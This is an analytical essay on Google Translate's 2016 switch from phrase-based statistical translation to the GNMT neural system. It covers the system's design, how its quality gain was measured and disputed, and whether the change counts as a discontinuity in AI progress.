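# Google Translate's 2016 switch to neural translation as a case of sudden AI progress

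## How Google Translate worked before 2016 and what replaced it

Google launched Google Translate, its free online translation service, in 2006, and for the first ten years the service relied mainly on phrase-based statistical machine translation. This method cuts a sentence into short word sequences, looks up translations of each in a table learned from bilingual text, and chooses the best-scoring combination. In autumn 2016 Google began to replace that system with Google Neural Machine Translation (GNMT), a single neural network trained on sentences paired with their translations.

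Google made the switch in stages. On 27 September, Le and Schuster (2016) announced in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* that GNMT now handled all Chinese-to-English requests on the web and in the mobile apps, about 18 million translations a day. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), the technical paper released with the announcement, describes the full design. On 15 November, Google moved translation between English and eight other languages to GNMT: French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. Google's post that day, *Found in translation*, said these pairs made up more than 35% of all queries and claimed a larger improvement "in a single leap" than in the previous ten years combined.

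A month later, on 14 December, *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) brought the story to a wide public in The New York Times Magazine. It reported that the overnight improvement roughly equalled the old system's total gains over its lifetime. It also disclosed that Google had run a trial in early September, moving a tenth of its Chinese-to-English users to the new system without telling them. Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, spoke of a "step function forward", meaning a sudden jump rather than gradual improvement. The case keeps coming up in arguments about sudden AI progress because a product with more than 500 million monthly users and a decade of engineering behind it seemed to advance by another decade at once.

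### The phrase-based system

Google's production system was proprietary, but its basic design had been published. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) described the design, and Och later co-wrote a Google paper on one of its main parts.

Training starts with a parallel corpus, a large body of sentences paired with human translations. Koehn and colleagues used the proceedings of the European Parliament, which contain over 20 million words in each of eleven languages. Software first works out which words in each sentence pair correspond. It then builds a phrase table from every pair of word sequences whose words correspond only to each other. Each entry's probability is the number of times the two sequences occur as a pair, divided by the number of times one of them occurs in any pair.

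A "phrase" here need not be a grammatical unit. German "es gibt" literally means "it gives" but corresponds to English "there is", and neither is a grammatical unit. When Koehn and colleagues removed all such phrases, the translations got worse. Phrases longer than three words added little.

The table does not settle the order of the output. For that there is a reordering score, which lowers the total whenever the system jumps about in the source sentence instead of going left to right. In its simplest form the penalty grows with the distance

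$$|a_i - b_{i-1} - 1|$$

where $a_i$ is the position of the first source word in the current phrase and $b_{i-1}$ is the position of the last source word in the phrase before it. Going straight on costs nothing.

The third part, the language model, ignores the source language and estimates how likely a string of words is in the target language. It does this from counts of n-grams, which are sequences of n words. A trigram model bases the probability of each word on the two words before it, so "a small house" scores better than "a house small". Because training requires text in only one language, the model could grow very large. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes training on up to 2 trillion tokens, which produced models with up to 300 billion n-grams. According to the University of Edinburgh, a language model published that year was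 a component of Google Translate.

The system then adds up the logarithms of these scores, each with its own weight:

$$\text{score} = \lambda_1 \log P_{\text{table}} + \lambda_2 \log P_{\text{reordering}} + \lambda_3 \log P_{\text{language}}$$

Foster's lecture slides, *Statistical Machine Translation*, give the general form, which allows any number of additional scores. Developers choose the weights that make the system perform best.

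The remaining step is to search for the best translation. Even a short sentence can be segmented, translated and ordered in too many ways for a computer to try them all. The decoder (the program that does the translating) therefore uses beam search. It builds the output from left to right, one phrase at a time, keeping a limited number of the best partial translations at each stage and discarding the rest. This is fast, but it can discard a partial translation that would have led to the best full translation.

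The manual for Moses, an open-source phrase-based system, gives the example of translating "das ist ein kleines haus". The toy phrase table has twelve entries that match part of this input, ten for single words and two for two-word sequences. The winning translation uses the entry that pairs "das ist" with "this is", which has a probability of 0.8, and then translates "ein" as "a", "kleines" as "small" and "haus" as "house". The probabilities of the four entries multiply to 0.16, whose natural logarithm is −1.83. The language model gives "this is a small house" a score of −27.09. The reordering score is 0 because the order is the same in both languages. With a weight of 1 on each score, the total is −28.92, the highest that the search finds.

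A second input, "ein haus ist das", comes out as "this is a house". The decoder takes the German words in the order fourth, third, first, second. The distance formula gives a total jump of 3 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 8 positions. The manual's example sets the reordering weight to zero, so these jumps don't lower the translation's score. In a real system they do, which causes problems.

The phrase table scores each phrase without regard to its neighbours, and the reordering score, in this simple form, depends only on distance. Only the language model uses words from earlier phrases, and it uses only the last few words of output. Nothing further back affects the score, and neither does any part of the source sentence outside the current phrase. Lewis-Kraus writes that by the next phrase the old system "doesn't know what the last one was", which is a little too strong because even a trigram model uses the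 last two words of output.

*The Operation Sequence Model*, by Durrani, Schmid and colleagues, shows how a phrase-based system mistranslated a German sentence with its verb at the end. The system had learned from its training text to translate "gegen ihre Kampagne stimmen" as a single phrase, "vote against your campaign", which included the change in word order. The test sentence had the same structure but more words between the preposition and the verb, and no stored phrase covered it. To produce "they would vote for", the decoder would have had to skip seven German words, translate "stimmen" and then go back. Instead it produced "they would for the legalization of abortion in Canada vote", because the language model's higher score for normal English did not outweigh the penalty for the jump. Raising the limit on jumps did not solve the problem, because search errors made translations worse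 overall when the limit was above eight words. Later research on reordering raised the limit to 15 and then 18 words in some systems, so the weakness varied in degree, but it was still part of the design.

### The neural system

GNMT uses one neural network in place of a phrase table, a reordering score and a separate language model. The network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers coming in by adjustable weights and passes the results on. In training, the computer runs source sentences through the network and adjusts the weights so that the human translation of each becomes a little more probable. Researchers call this end-to-end learning because a single model goes from raw input to final output without separately built stages. Wu and colleagues built the network from an encoder, a decoder and an attention module that connects them.

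The encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), one for each input symbol. It has eight long short-term memory (LSTM) layers of 1,024 units each. An LSTM layer processes a sequence one symbol at a time and maintains a memory, using learned gates to control what enters the memory, what stays in it and what comes out. Deep stacks of these layers are hard to train, so the team used residual connections, which help the training signal reach the lower layers by adding a layer's input to its output. The bottom layer processes the sentence in both directions because the information needed for an output word may be anywhere in the source. In the example above, the vector for "ein" would depend on both "das ist" to its left and "kleines haus" to its right.

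Attention decides which of these vectors matter for the next output word. A small network compares the decoder's state with every source vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ and computes a score $s_t$. The scores become weights, and the weights produce a blend:

$$p_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(s_k)}, \qquad \mathbf{a}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{M} p_t\,\mathbf{x}_t$$

$M$ is the number of source symbols, and the weights $p_t$ are positive and add up to 1. Suppose that, after "this is a", the weights on the five German words were 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.1. The blend $\mathbf{a}_i$ would then consist mostly of the vector for "kleines", and "small" would be a likely next word. The network learns to assign these weights in the same training as everything else, without labels showing which words correspond.

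The decoder is another eight LSTM layers of 1,024 units. At each step it combines the attention blend with the output so far and computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole translation $Y$ of a source sentence $X$ is the product over its $N$ steps:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid y_0, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1};\ \mathbf{x}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{x}_M)$$

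Here $y_0$ is a fixed symbol that marks the start of the sentence. For "this is a small house", the factors are the probability of "this", then of "is" after "this", then of "a" after "this is", and so on up to a symbol that marks the end. Each probability also depends on all the German words.

Each factor in this product depends on the whole source sentence and all of the output so far, whereas in the old system a phrase-table entry depended on one phrase and a trigram probability on the two preceding words. In the sentence about Canada, a decoder that has produced "they would" can attend to "stimmen" at the far end of the German clause without any penalty for distance, though training isn't guaranteed to teach it to do so.

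The network was large for its time, and Google's internal training sets were 100 to 1,000 times as big as the public ones for the same languages. To translate fast enough for users, Google switched most of the arithmetic to 8-bit and 16-bit integers and ran the network on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its own chips for fast low-precision calculation.

A decoder of this kind chooses from a fixed list, while real text keeps bringing up new names, numbers and compounds. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by cutting words into wordpieces. Their example is the headline "Jet makers feud over seat width with big orders at stake", which turns into thirteen pieces:

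`_J et _makers _fe ud _over _seat _width _with _big _orders _at _stake`

The underscore marks the beginning of a word. "Jet" and "feud" are split in two, and the other words stay whole. An algorithm builds a vocabulary of a set size from the training text, aiming to split that text into as few pieces as possible. The vocabulary size was 32,000 in the models that Google tested against its old system. The network can combine pieces to write words that were not in its training text. Both languages share one set of pieces, which makes it easier for the network to learn to copy names unchanged from one language to the other.

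GNMT also relies on beam search, now one piece at a time, and raw probability turns out to be a poor guide for it. Every additional piece multiplies in another number below 1, so short translations win too often. Length normalisation corrects this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by

$$lp(Y) = \frac{(5+|Y|)^{\alpha}}{(5+1)^{\alpha}}$$

where $|Y|$ is the length of the output and $\alpha$ was normally 0.2. Take a candidate of five pieces with a log-probability of −4.0 and one of ten pieces with −4.2. The short one leads on the raw figures, but after the division they stand at −3.61 and −3.50, and the longer one wins. The phrase-based systems had the same bias and a cruder remedy, a fixed bonus for each output word.

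The coverage penalty addresses a well-known fault of early neural systems, which was leaving out part of the source. It adds up the attention that each source symbol receives over the whole output. If a symbol's total is below 1, the candidate's score falls by 0.2 times the absolute value of the total's natural logarithm, so a total of 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.46. A translation that skips a clause therefore drops in the ranking. This only partly fixed the problem, and Le and Schuster conceded at the launch that GNMT still dropped words and mistranslated proper names and rare terms. It also translated each sentence without considering the paragraph around it.

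### BLEU and the side-by-side rating

Google measured both systems in two ways. The first, BLEU, is an automatic score from 0 to 100. It is based on the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human reference translation. BLEU takes the geometric average of these four shares and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. It takes very little computation, and researchers use it to compare systems on the test sets of WMT, a yearly public machine translation competition.

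BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a particular wording rather than its meaning. A good translation that uses other words loses points, while one that drops a "not" may lose very few. BLEU is even cruder on single sentences, because in its basic form it gives zero to any sentence without a matching four-word sequence. *Statistical Machine Translation Systems* (2014), a set of lecture slides from Cambridge University Engineering Department, includes the output "private manufacturing enterprises also reported a foreign trade management right", which scores zero even though it gives a reader at least a rough idea of the subject.

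Over a large test set such accidents matter less, but a system can still gain BLEU points without getting better. Wu and colleagues tried a second round of training that rewarded the network directly for overlap with the reference translation. On English-to-French, its BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Raters scored only 500 sentences and the BLEU gain was small, so they may have missed a slight improvement. Because the benefit was in doubt, the team left this extra training out of its tests on Google's own data.

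Those human averages come from side-by-side ratings, in which people fluent in both languages score competing translations of the same sentence from 0 to 6. A 0 means complete nonsense. A 2 means the translation keeps some of the meaning but misses significant parts, a 4 means it keeps most of the meaning but may have grammar mistakes, and a 6 means both meaning and grammar are perfect. These ratings are much closer to what users care about than BLEU is.

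Human evaluation also has limits. Wu and colleagues observed that raters did not always fully understand the sentences, and human translations averaged only around 5, which suggests that raters and translators differed in skill or standards. Raters also saw isolated sentences, so a system would not lose points for translating the same name in two ways within one article. The sample consisted of well-formed sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, which left out the odd fragments of language that Google had found many people use the service for, as Lewis-Kraus reports.

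## How large the gain in quality was

Google's main evidence for the gain is a test that Wu and colleagues ran on the company's production systems. It covered translation from English into Spanish, French and Chinese, and from each of these into English. For each of the six directions, the team drew 500 sentences at random from Wikipedia and news websites. Bilingual raters saw three translations of each sentence side by side, produced by the old phrase-based system, GNMT and a person fluent in both languages, and scored each on the 0-to-6 scale. Scientific American's *Deep Learning Boosts Google Translate Tool*, a news report from the day of the announcement, describes the test as blind, meaning that raters did not know where each translation came from.

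| Direction | Old system | GNMT | Human | Gain in points | Share of gap to human closed | Share of gap to 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 0.543 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 0.363 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 0.559 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 0.315 | 63% | 28% |
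| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 0.297 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 0.569 | 60% | 25% |

The ratings and the shares of the gap to human translators come from Wu and colleagues. The gains in points and the last column are calculated from the ratings.

GNMT scored higher than the old system in all six translation directions, by 0.30 to 0.57 points and by 0.44 on average. Chinese to English rose from below 4, the score for keeping most of the meaning, to above it. The other five directions were already above 4.

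By Google's own standards these were big improvements. Mike Schuster, who led the GNMT project, put the threshold for a significant change worth launching at 0.1 points in a talk the following year (Schuster 2017, *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*). The smallest gain in the table is about three times that. The talk's slides also list gains above 0.5 for almost all language pairs, and of 0.6 to 1.5 for translation into English from Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. The slides don't describe the tests behind these numbers, and three of the six published gains are below 0.5. Still, the numbers suggest that the published test, in which four of the six directions were between European languages, missed the languages that improved most.

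### What "60% fewer errors" means

The paper's abstract says that GNMT reduced translation errors by an average of 60%, and Le and Schuster gave a range of 55% to 85%. Neither figure comes from counting errors. Both express how much of the distance between the old system and the human translators GNMT covered. For English to Spanish the calculation is

$$\frac{\text{GNMT} - \text{old}}{\text{human} - \text{old}} = \frac{5.428 - 4.885}{5.504 - 4.885} = \frac{0.543}{0.619} \approx 0.877$$

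which Wu and colleagues print as 87%. The six percentages in the table average about 69%, so the abstract slightly undersells the paper's own results.

This method treats the human average as the best possible score. If the target is a perfect 6 instead, the English-to-Spanish gain of 0.543 points closes about 49% of the 1.115-point gap. For Chinese to English, the figure drops from 60% to 25%, and the average over all six directions is about a third. The data don't show that six in ten mistakes disappeared, which is how most people would read "60% fewer errors".

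Using the human average makes sense because these raters gave even human translations between 4.6 and 5.5, so no system could realistically have reached 6. But the human average depends on who did the translating, and weaker translators make the machine look better. The percentage of the gap closed is also unstable when the old system was close to the human level. French to English had the smallest gain in points but the second-highest percentage, because only 0.358 points separated the old system from the human translators. If the human translations had averaged 0.1 points more, GNMT would have closed 65% of the gap instead of 83%. If they had averaged 0.1 points less, it would have closed 115%.

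With 500 sentences, an error of 0.1 is quite possible. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error, but if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, each average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 0.063. The smallest gain over the old system, 0.297, is almost five times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it. The remaining gap between GNMT and the human translators in French to English is 0.061, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The gain in points is therefore more certain than the percentages.

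Another reason for some caution is that Lewis-Kraus lists "a very big measurement error in the paper" among the last-minute problems before the launch. He treats the error as resolved but doesn't explain what it was.

### The public English-to-French test

Wu and colleagues also tested GNMT by having it translate 500 English sentences from the 2014 WMT competition into French. They compared an ensemble of eight separately trained networks, which translate together, with a phrase-based system from the University of Edinburgh. The phrase-based translations averaged 3.87, the neural ones 4.46 and the human ones 4.82. The gain of 0.59 points closed 62% of the gap to the human translations. The result was therefore much the same on publicly available sentences and against a strong system that Google had not built.

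A rating average also means little outside its own test. Human translations from English into French averaged 4.82 in this test and 5.496 in the production test. The two tests used different sentences and translators, and perhaps different raters. These changes moved the average by 0.68 points, more than any gain in the table above from the switch from phrase-based to neural translation.

Single ratings could be plainly wrong. One test sentence describes someone spotted "by a dog walker trapped in the quarry". Wu and colleagues point out that the phrase-based French translation had grammar mistakes and changed the meaning, but it got a 6. The neural translation, which put a dog sled in the quarry, got a 2. In another sentence, recent events had "unnerved" foreign investors, but in the neural translation the events had attracted them. The rater gave that a 2 and the phrase-based translation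 a 5. The neural translation is good French, so a reader who didn't know the original would have no reason to doubt it.

BLEU also rose on these sentences, from 37.0 to 40.35, and this larger rise came with clearly better ratings. The extra training aimed at raising BLEU had not improved the ratings, and Schuster reported in his slides at the end of 2017 that people still saw no difference from it.

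### The March 2016 test and the lifetime claim

The claim that made the case famous is based on an earlier test, which Google did not publish. In March 2016, according to Lewis-Kraus, Schuster's team compared its neural system with the production system on English and French. Hughes, the director of Google Translate, had advised against this pair because the production system handled it so well that an improvement would not be obvious. The neural system scored seven BLEU points higher. Engineers at the time considered a gain of one point very good and two outstanding, and Hughes told the team that the production system had improved by less than half as much in the previous four years.

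To make sure the metric alone didn't account for this improvement, Google also had contractors rate sample sentences. Their average rating rose by 0.4, the gain that Lewis-Kraus equates with all the progress the old system had made over its lifetime.

The gain of 0.4 is plausible, since GNMT's published gain from English to French was 0.363 and the average over all six directions was 0.44. The comparison with the old system's lifetime gains is much harder to check, because no public series of ratings confirms it. Google's own statements also differ. Its launch post made the ten-year claim for the whole service, while Schuster wrote in his slides only that "some" improvements were as big as those of the last ten years combined.

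The closest thing to a public record of the service's BLEU scores is an animated chart in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020), which begins shortly after the service started in 2006. The text gives no values for the early years. It reports that a later round of changes raised BLEU by an average of 5 points over more than 100 languages, and by 7 points for the 50 languages with the least training data. Caswell and Liang call this comparable to the gain from the 2016 switch. Their comparison is consistent with the seven-point gain in the March test, but it doesn't help verify the rating claim.

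If the lifetime figure is literally true and ten years of work added only 0.4 points, Google's English-to-French translations from 2006 would already have scored about 4.5 in the published test, well into the range where most of the meaning survives. That is possible, since French has plenty of training text, but the scale may instead be too compressed near the top to show much of the improvement over those ten years. In either case, the neural system may have matched a decade of progress partly because that progress was small on this measure.

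The seven BLEU points need similar care, because BLEU scores from different test sets cannot be compared. Lewis-Kraus puts the best English-French scores of the time in the high 20s, yet the Edinburgh system scored 37.0 on the 2014 competition sentences. One of Wu and colleagues' English-to-French models reached 31.4 on sentences from the 2012 and 2013 competitions, while their best models of the same general design averaged 38.95 on those from 2014. The difference of more than seven points came mostly from the change of test set. BLEU gains also do not correspond to fixed gains in ratings. A gain of seven BLEU points accompanied a gain of 0.4 rating points in the March test, while a gain of 3.35 accompanied one of 0.59 in the public test.

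### What users and outside researchers found

Some users noticed the change before Google announced it. Jun Rekimoto, a professor of human-computer interaction at the University of Tokyo, saw posts about it one night in early November and began testing it, according to Lewis-Kraus. Rekimoto first compared Google's Japanese translation of a few sentences from *The Great Gatsby* with two published translations, and found it slightly unnatural in places but "more transparent" than Haruki Murakami's. In a second, better-known experiment, Rekimoto translated the opening of Hemingway's "The Snows of Kilimanjaro" into Japanese, had Google translate it back into English and asked readers to guess which version was the machine's.

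The passage ends with a leopard's carcass near the summit and Hemingway's remark that no one has explained what the leopard was seeking there. The old system's version of this remark ended with "there is no that nobody explained". The new system produced "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude". Lewis-Kraus considered the missing article before "leopard" the only real sign in the passage that a machine had translated it.

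This vivid before-and-after comparison is one user's observation about one passage. Rekimoto chose the text and wrote the Japanese, which may have followed Hemingway's sentence structure closely and so been easy to translate back into English. The story is also famous enough that its English text could have been in the training data. Thousands of people then posted their own experiments, some successful and others mainly funny. The episode does show that the difference was big enough for ordinary users to see, at least in Japanese, one of the languages for which Schuster later reported the largest gains.

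Researchers outside Google mostly accepted that the new system was better. The translation-industry news site Slator asked a dozen experts about the paper in autumn 2016. Rico Sennrich, a machine translation researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was confident that GNMT substantially surpassed Google's old system, though he had several criticisms of the paper. Juan Alonso, who ran development at a rival company, Lucy Software, found the reported quality "really impressive" but noted that it was measured on 500 sentences and on a few language pairs with large amounts of training data.

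Joss Moorkens of Dublin City University had independent evidence, though not on Google's systems. Moorkens's group was comparing neural and phrase-based translations of educational texts. In English to German and English to Portuguese, the neural output had far fewer word-order errors, which agreed with a recent paper by Bentivogli and colleagues, but wrong word choices remained. When people ranked translations into German, Portuguese, Russian and Greek, they clearly preferred the neural ones, but these were not always quicker for a person to correct.

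Moorkens also found that the improvement varied by language, citing English to Russian as a weaker result. Schuster's slides list a score for Russian to English of −0.08 before the team introduced wordpieces and +0.46 afterwards. For English to Russian, the scores are −0.12 and +0.26. If these scores are differences in rating between the neural system and the old phrase-based one, as seems likely, an early version of Google's neural system was slightly worse for Russian.

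Google's published test covered only three languages besides English, so it could not show how much quality varied across the service. Teach You Backwards' *Qualitative Analysis of Google Translate across 108 Languages*, a lexicographic project's study first released in 2019, gives a failure rate of 12.5% for Afrikaans and 70% for Zulu. The study did not test the old system in the same way, so these figures don't measure a gain. They do show that the quality Wu and colleagues found in Spanish or French could not be assumed for the other languages.

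The choice of text matters as much as the choice of language. Wu and colleagues left difficult cases and anything longer than a sentence for future work. Schuster's slides list inputs that still went wrong in late 2017. "5 days ago" became "six days ago" in Korean, although on average the neural system handled numbers better than the old one. The meaningless input "xxx" became the Chinese for "Oxford dictionary". Longer texts with more at stake were also a problem. Teach You Backwards cites a study of discharge instructions at a San Francisco hospital, in which 8% of Google's translations into Chinese and 2% of those into Spanish had the potential for "significant harm". A few such mistakes would hardly change an average rating over 500 sentences.

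### The dispute over human quality

Press coverage in September 2016 claimed much more than the ratings showed. HotHardware ran the headline *Google Translate Has Reached Human-Like Accuracy Thanks To Neural Machine Translation Engine*. At the team's party that week, Schuster complained to Lewis-Kraus about another headline, according to which Google called its translations indistinguishable from those of humans. Schuster often repeated that the paper's message was "It's much better than it was before, but not as good as humans".

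The paper was partly to blame. Its subtitle is "Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation". It calls human and GNMT translations "nearly indistinguishable" in some cases, but limits this claim to relatively simple, isolated sentences. Moorkens told Slator that "Narrowing the Gap" would have been a better title, and Sennrich said the claim to bridge the gap "raises wrong expectations". Schuster replied that the paper claims only to approach the accuracy of average bilingual translators, and only on some of the test sets.

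GNMT came within 0.08 points of the human translations in English to Spanish and French to English. In the two Chinese directions it was 0.37 and 0.39 points behind, which is more than it had gained over the old system in English to French. The human standard was also not especially high. Wu and colleagues describe their translators as fluent in both languages, but many bilingual people could not translate professionally.

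Kirti Vashee, an independent translation technology consultant, was harsher, telling Slator that people are bad at comparing more than two translations at once, and that Google had taken a 10% improvement in BLEU and publicised it as a 55% to 85% reduction in errors. Schuster correctly answered that BLEU and side-by-side ratings are different scores. Google had calculated the reduction from the ratings. But Vashee had a point about the presentation. In the public English-to-French test, BLEU rose by 9% and the average rating rose by 15%, while the gap to human translators, measured by the same ratings, shrank by 62%. Google's announcement used the last kind of figure, which sounds by far the most impressive.

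Google's later assessment was closer to the critics' view than to the headlines. In 2020, after further improvements, Caswell and Liang of Google wrote that the best systems still lagged significantly behind human translators in all but the most specific tasks.

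## Whether it was a jump: research, project and launch

Users of Google Translate saw the change overnight, but Google's engineers had spent nine months on it, and researchers elsewhere had followed the rise of neural translation for two years. How much the switch looks like a jump depends heavily on which of these timelines is considered.

### The public benchmark

The English-to-French test from the 2014 WMT competition is the most useful public record because researchers ran both phrase-based and neural systems on it. Edinburgh's phrase-based system scored 37.0 BLEU. Luong and colleagues then scored 37.5 with an ensemble of neural networks, which according to Wu and colleagues was perhaps the first time neural translation had beaten the older method. The Chinese search company Baidu published a score of 40.4 in June 2016, and Google published a score of 41.16 for GNMT in September.

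| System | French, single system | French, ensemble | German, single system | German, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | – | 20.7 | – |
| Luong and colleagues | 33.1 | 37.5 | – | – |
| Baidu | 39.2 | 40.4 | 20.6 | – |
| GNMT | 38.95 | 40.35 | 24.67 | 26.20 |
| GNMT with extra training for BLEU | 39.92 | 41.16 | 24.60 | 26.30 |

All the scores are for translation from English and come from Wu and colleagues.

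On French, GNMT beat the previous record, held by Baidu's ensemble, by only 0.76 BLEU points, and it needed the extra training for BLEU, which had not changed human ratings. Without that training, it scored 0.05 points lower than Baidu's ensemble. GNMT did have the advantage of being self-contained, whereas Baidu's best results depended on a separate program that matched words between the two languages.

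The German results look different from the French ones. The public training set has 5 million sentence pairs, compared with 36 million for French, and German has many more word forms. None of the earlier neural systems that Wu and colleagues list had beaten the phrase-based score of 20.7, but a single GNMT network beat it by about four points. Even a version that worked with whole words scored 23.12, so wordpieces explain only part of the lead.

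Progress on the German test then sped up. NLP-progress' *Machine translation*, a public list of benchmark results, gives a score of 35.0 for a 2018 system by Edunov and colleagues. That is 8.7 points above GNMT's best score from 2016, which was 5.6 points above the phrase-based score from 2014. The comparison is rough, partly because the 2018 system was also trained on machine-translated text. Still, GNMT seems to be part of a period of fast progress rather than a single leap.

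The methods also overlapped, as researchers had added neural networks to phrase-based systems as components before end-to-end systems worked well. One such addition brought what Wu and colleagues call an impressive improvement. The general approach was not new by 2016 either. *Deep Learning Takes on Translation*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the advances in translation as following "dramatic strides" in speech recognition and image analysis.

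But a lead of half a point on public data was weak evidence that a neural network would beat Google Translate. Neural systems had tended to lose to phrase-based ones when both were trained on very large amounts of data, and Google had far more data than the public sets contain. Wu and colleagues note that nobody had systematically compared neural translation with a large production system.

### From three papers to a launch

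Lewis-Kraus traces the project to September 2014, when three papers appeared within about a week and showed how neural networks could handle sequences of words. Le, who later co-wrote Google's launch announcement, was an author of one, and academics in Canada and Germany wrote the other two. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought at the time that the follow-up work would take at least five more years, but Google launched GNMT two years later.

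Two engineers, Yonghui Wu and Zhifeng Chen, joined Schuster in autumn 2015 and spent two months of that time just reproducing Le's old results. Le's code was custom-written and did not work with TensorFlow, Google's new machine-learning software. Le was available to help but could not always explain the code.

In February 2016, over lunch at a company retreat, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google Brain, the company's neural-network research group, proposed to Hughes that Google replace its phrase-based system that year. Hughes knew that people at Google and elsewhere had tried for years, with little success, to make neural translation work at production scale, and he guessed that it might take three years. Dean replied that they could do it "by the end of the year". The test in which the neural system gained seven BLEU points took place a month later, and by mid-March Hughes had suspended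 all projects on the old system.

The team grew from three people to more than 30 by April. Hughes suggested asking for 1,000 more graphics processors (GPUs) to train the networks, Schuster asked for 2,000, and the 2,000 arrived ten days later. At least 20 people at a time ran week-long experiments. One model suddenly began dropping every number in a sentence, for no apparent reason.

Most of the gains in this period were small. Schuster told Lewis-Kraus that wordpieces, the coverage penalty and length normalisation each improved results by maybe a few percentage points. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the coverage penalty and length normalisation together raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on an English-to-French development set. The one big surprise in quality had come in March, before most of the team joined.

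Baidu's June paper described a similar design, with scores about equal to those from Google's internal tests in February and March. Schuster said it felt like "someone looking through our shoulder". Google could have published earlier but put the launch first. If it had published its March results, its September paper would have looked much less sudden. Two companies reached the same level within months of each other, which suggests that the advance did not depend on one team's discovery.

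Hughes forecast that the project would take three years, but it took nine months, so the launch came a little over two years early. By Hinton's estimate, it came at least three years early. Both errors were serious, but they are small compared with a claim of ten years' progress at once. People close to the work expected neural networks to reach translation, but not so soon; Lewis-Kraus reports that Hughes had seen the proposal coming.

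### Speed, cost and overhang

In February 2016 the neural system took ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. To find out how much slowness people would tolerate, the Translate team deliberately delayed translations for a small share of users. Users didn't notice when translations took twice or even five times as long as usual, but they did notice an eightfold slowdown. Schuster told Chen that there must be some way to make the system fast enough, though Schuster didn't know what it was.

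By May the team had concluded that it needed TPUs. Google had not designed these chips for translation, and the design was nearly complete when Le's 2014 paper appeared. Dean had calculated that if everyone spoke to their Android phones for three minutes a day, the company would have to double or triple its computing capacity. Faster chips would let it do that without new buildings. The chips did not run the translation system properly at first, and Wu spent two months working with a hardware engineer to find out why.

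Wu and colleagues timed GNMT translating 6,003 English sentences into French. A machine with two ordinary processors (CPUs) took 1,322 seconds. With a TPU added, it took 384 seconds, 3.4 times as fast, and the BLEU score was practically the same (31.21 instead of 31.20). With a GPU instead, it took 3,028 seconds, because the software did not use the GPU's full capacity.

The saving matters because Google Translate handled about 140 billion words a day, or 7 billion sentences if the average sentence has 20 words. Translating them at the speeds in this test would keep about 18,000 of the CPU machines busy around the clock, or about 5,200 machines with TPUs. These rough figures ignore peaks in demand and differences between languages, but they show why cost was an obstacle for a service that, as Lewis-Kraus notes, earned very little.

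This is the basis for explaining the jump as an overhang, a capability that exists in research but is not yet in use. A company can offer free translation to hundreds of millions of people only if each translation costs almost nothing, so a better system may go unused until hardware makes it cheap to run. Users then receive the whole improvement at once. Chen's recollection supports this explanation. Chen told Lewis-Kraus that the team was unsure whether its code would run properly on TPUs but certain that the project would fail without them.

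The overhang was short, though. Google first showed that its neural system beat the production system in March 2016, and users began to get it in September. Before March, Google had no finished capability that cost could hold back. TPUs were also only part of the solution. In the published test, even the CPU machine averaged 0.22 seconds per sentence, compared with ten seconds in February. The figures aren't directly comparable, because translating sentences in batches is more efficient than translating them one at a time, but better software must have accounted for much of the improvement.

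Cost explains why users waited those last months, but the earlier progress explains more of why the new system was so much better. On the public French test, the scores of single neural networks rose from 33.1 to about 39 within two years, and for part of that time they were below the phrase-based system's score. Google had no reason to give its users a worse product, so they saw none of this progress until the new system was well ahead.

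Each language switched overnight, but the launch across the whole service was gradual. Google moved eight languages to neural translation in November 2016 and aimed to add eight a month until the end of 2017.

### How many years of progress arrived at once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a method for measuring such jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came, compared with what the earlier trend would have led one to expect. It calls 10 to 100 years moderate and at least 100 years large. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation, which amounts to

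$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{\text{progress since last data point}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since last data point}$$

In its example, a technology improves by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 units in five years. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

According to Hughes, Google Translate's old system had improved by less than 3.5 BLEU points in four years, or less than 0.875 points a year. At that rate, a seven-point jump represents more than eight years of progress. Google hasn't published the old system's exact gain, but if it was 2.8 points, the jump would equal ten years of progress, and if it was 2 points, 14 years. The jump would equal a hundred years only if the old system had gained 0.28 points.

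The ratings give a similar estimate. If the new system's gain of 0.4 equalled everything the old one had gained since 2006, it represented about ten years of earlier progress. Allowing for the time between the March test and the November launch reduces either estimate by roughly eight months. On Google's internal measures, the switch was close to the threshold for a moderate discontinuity and far below the threshold for a large one.

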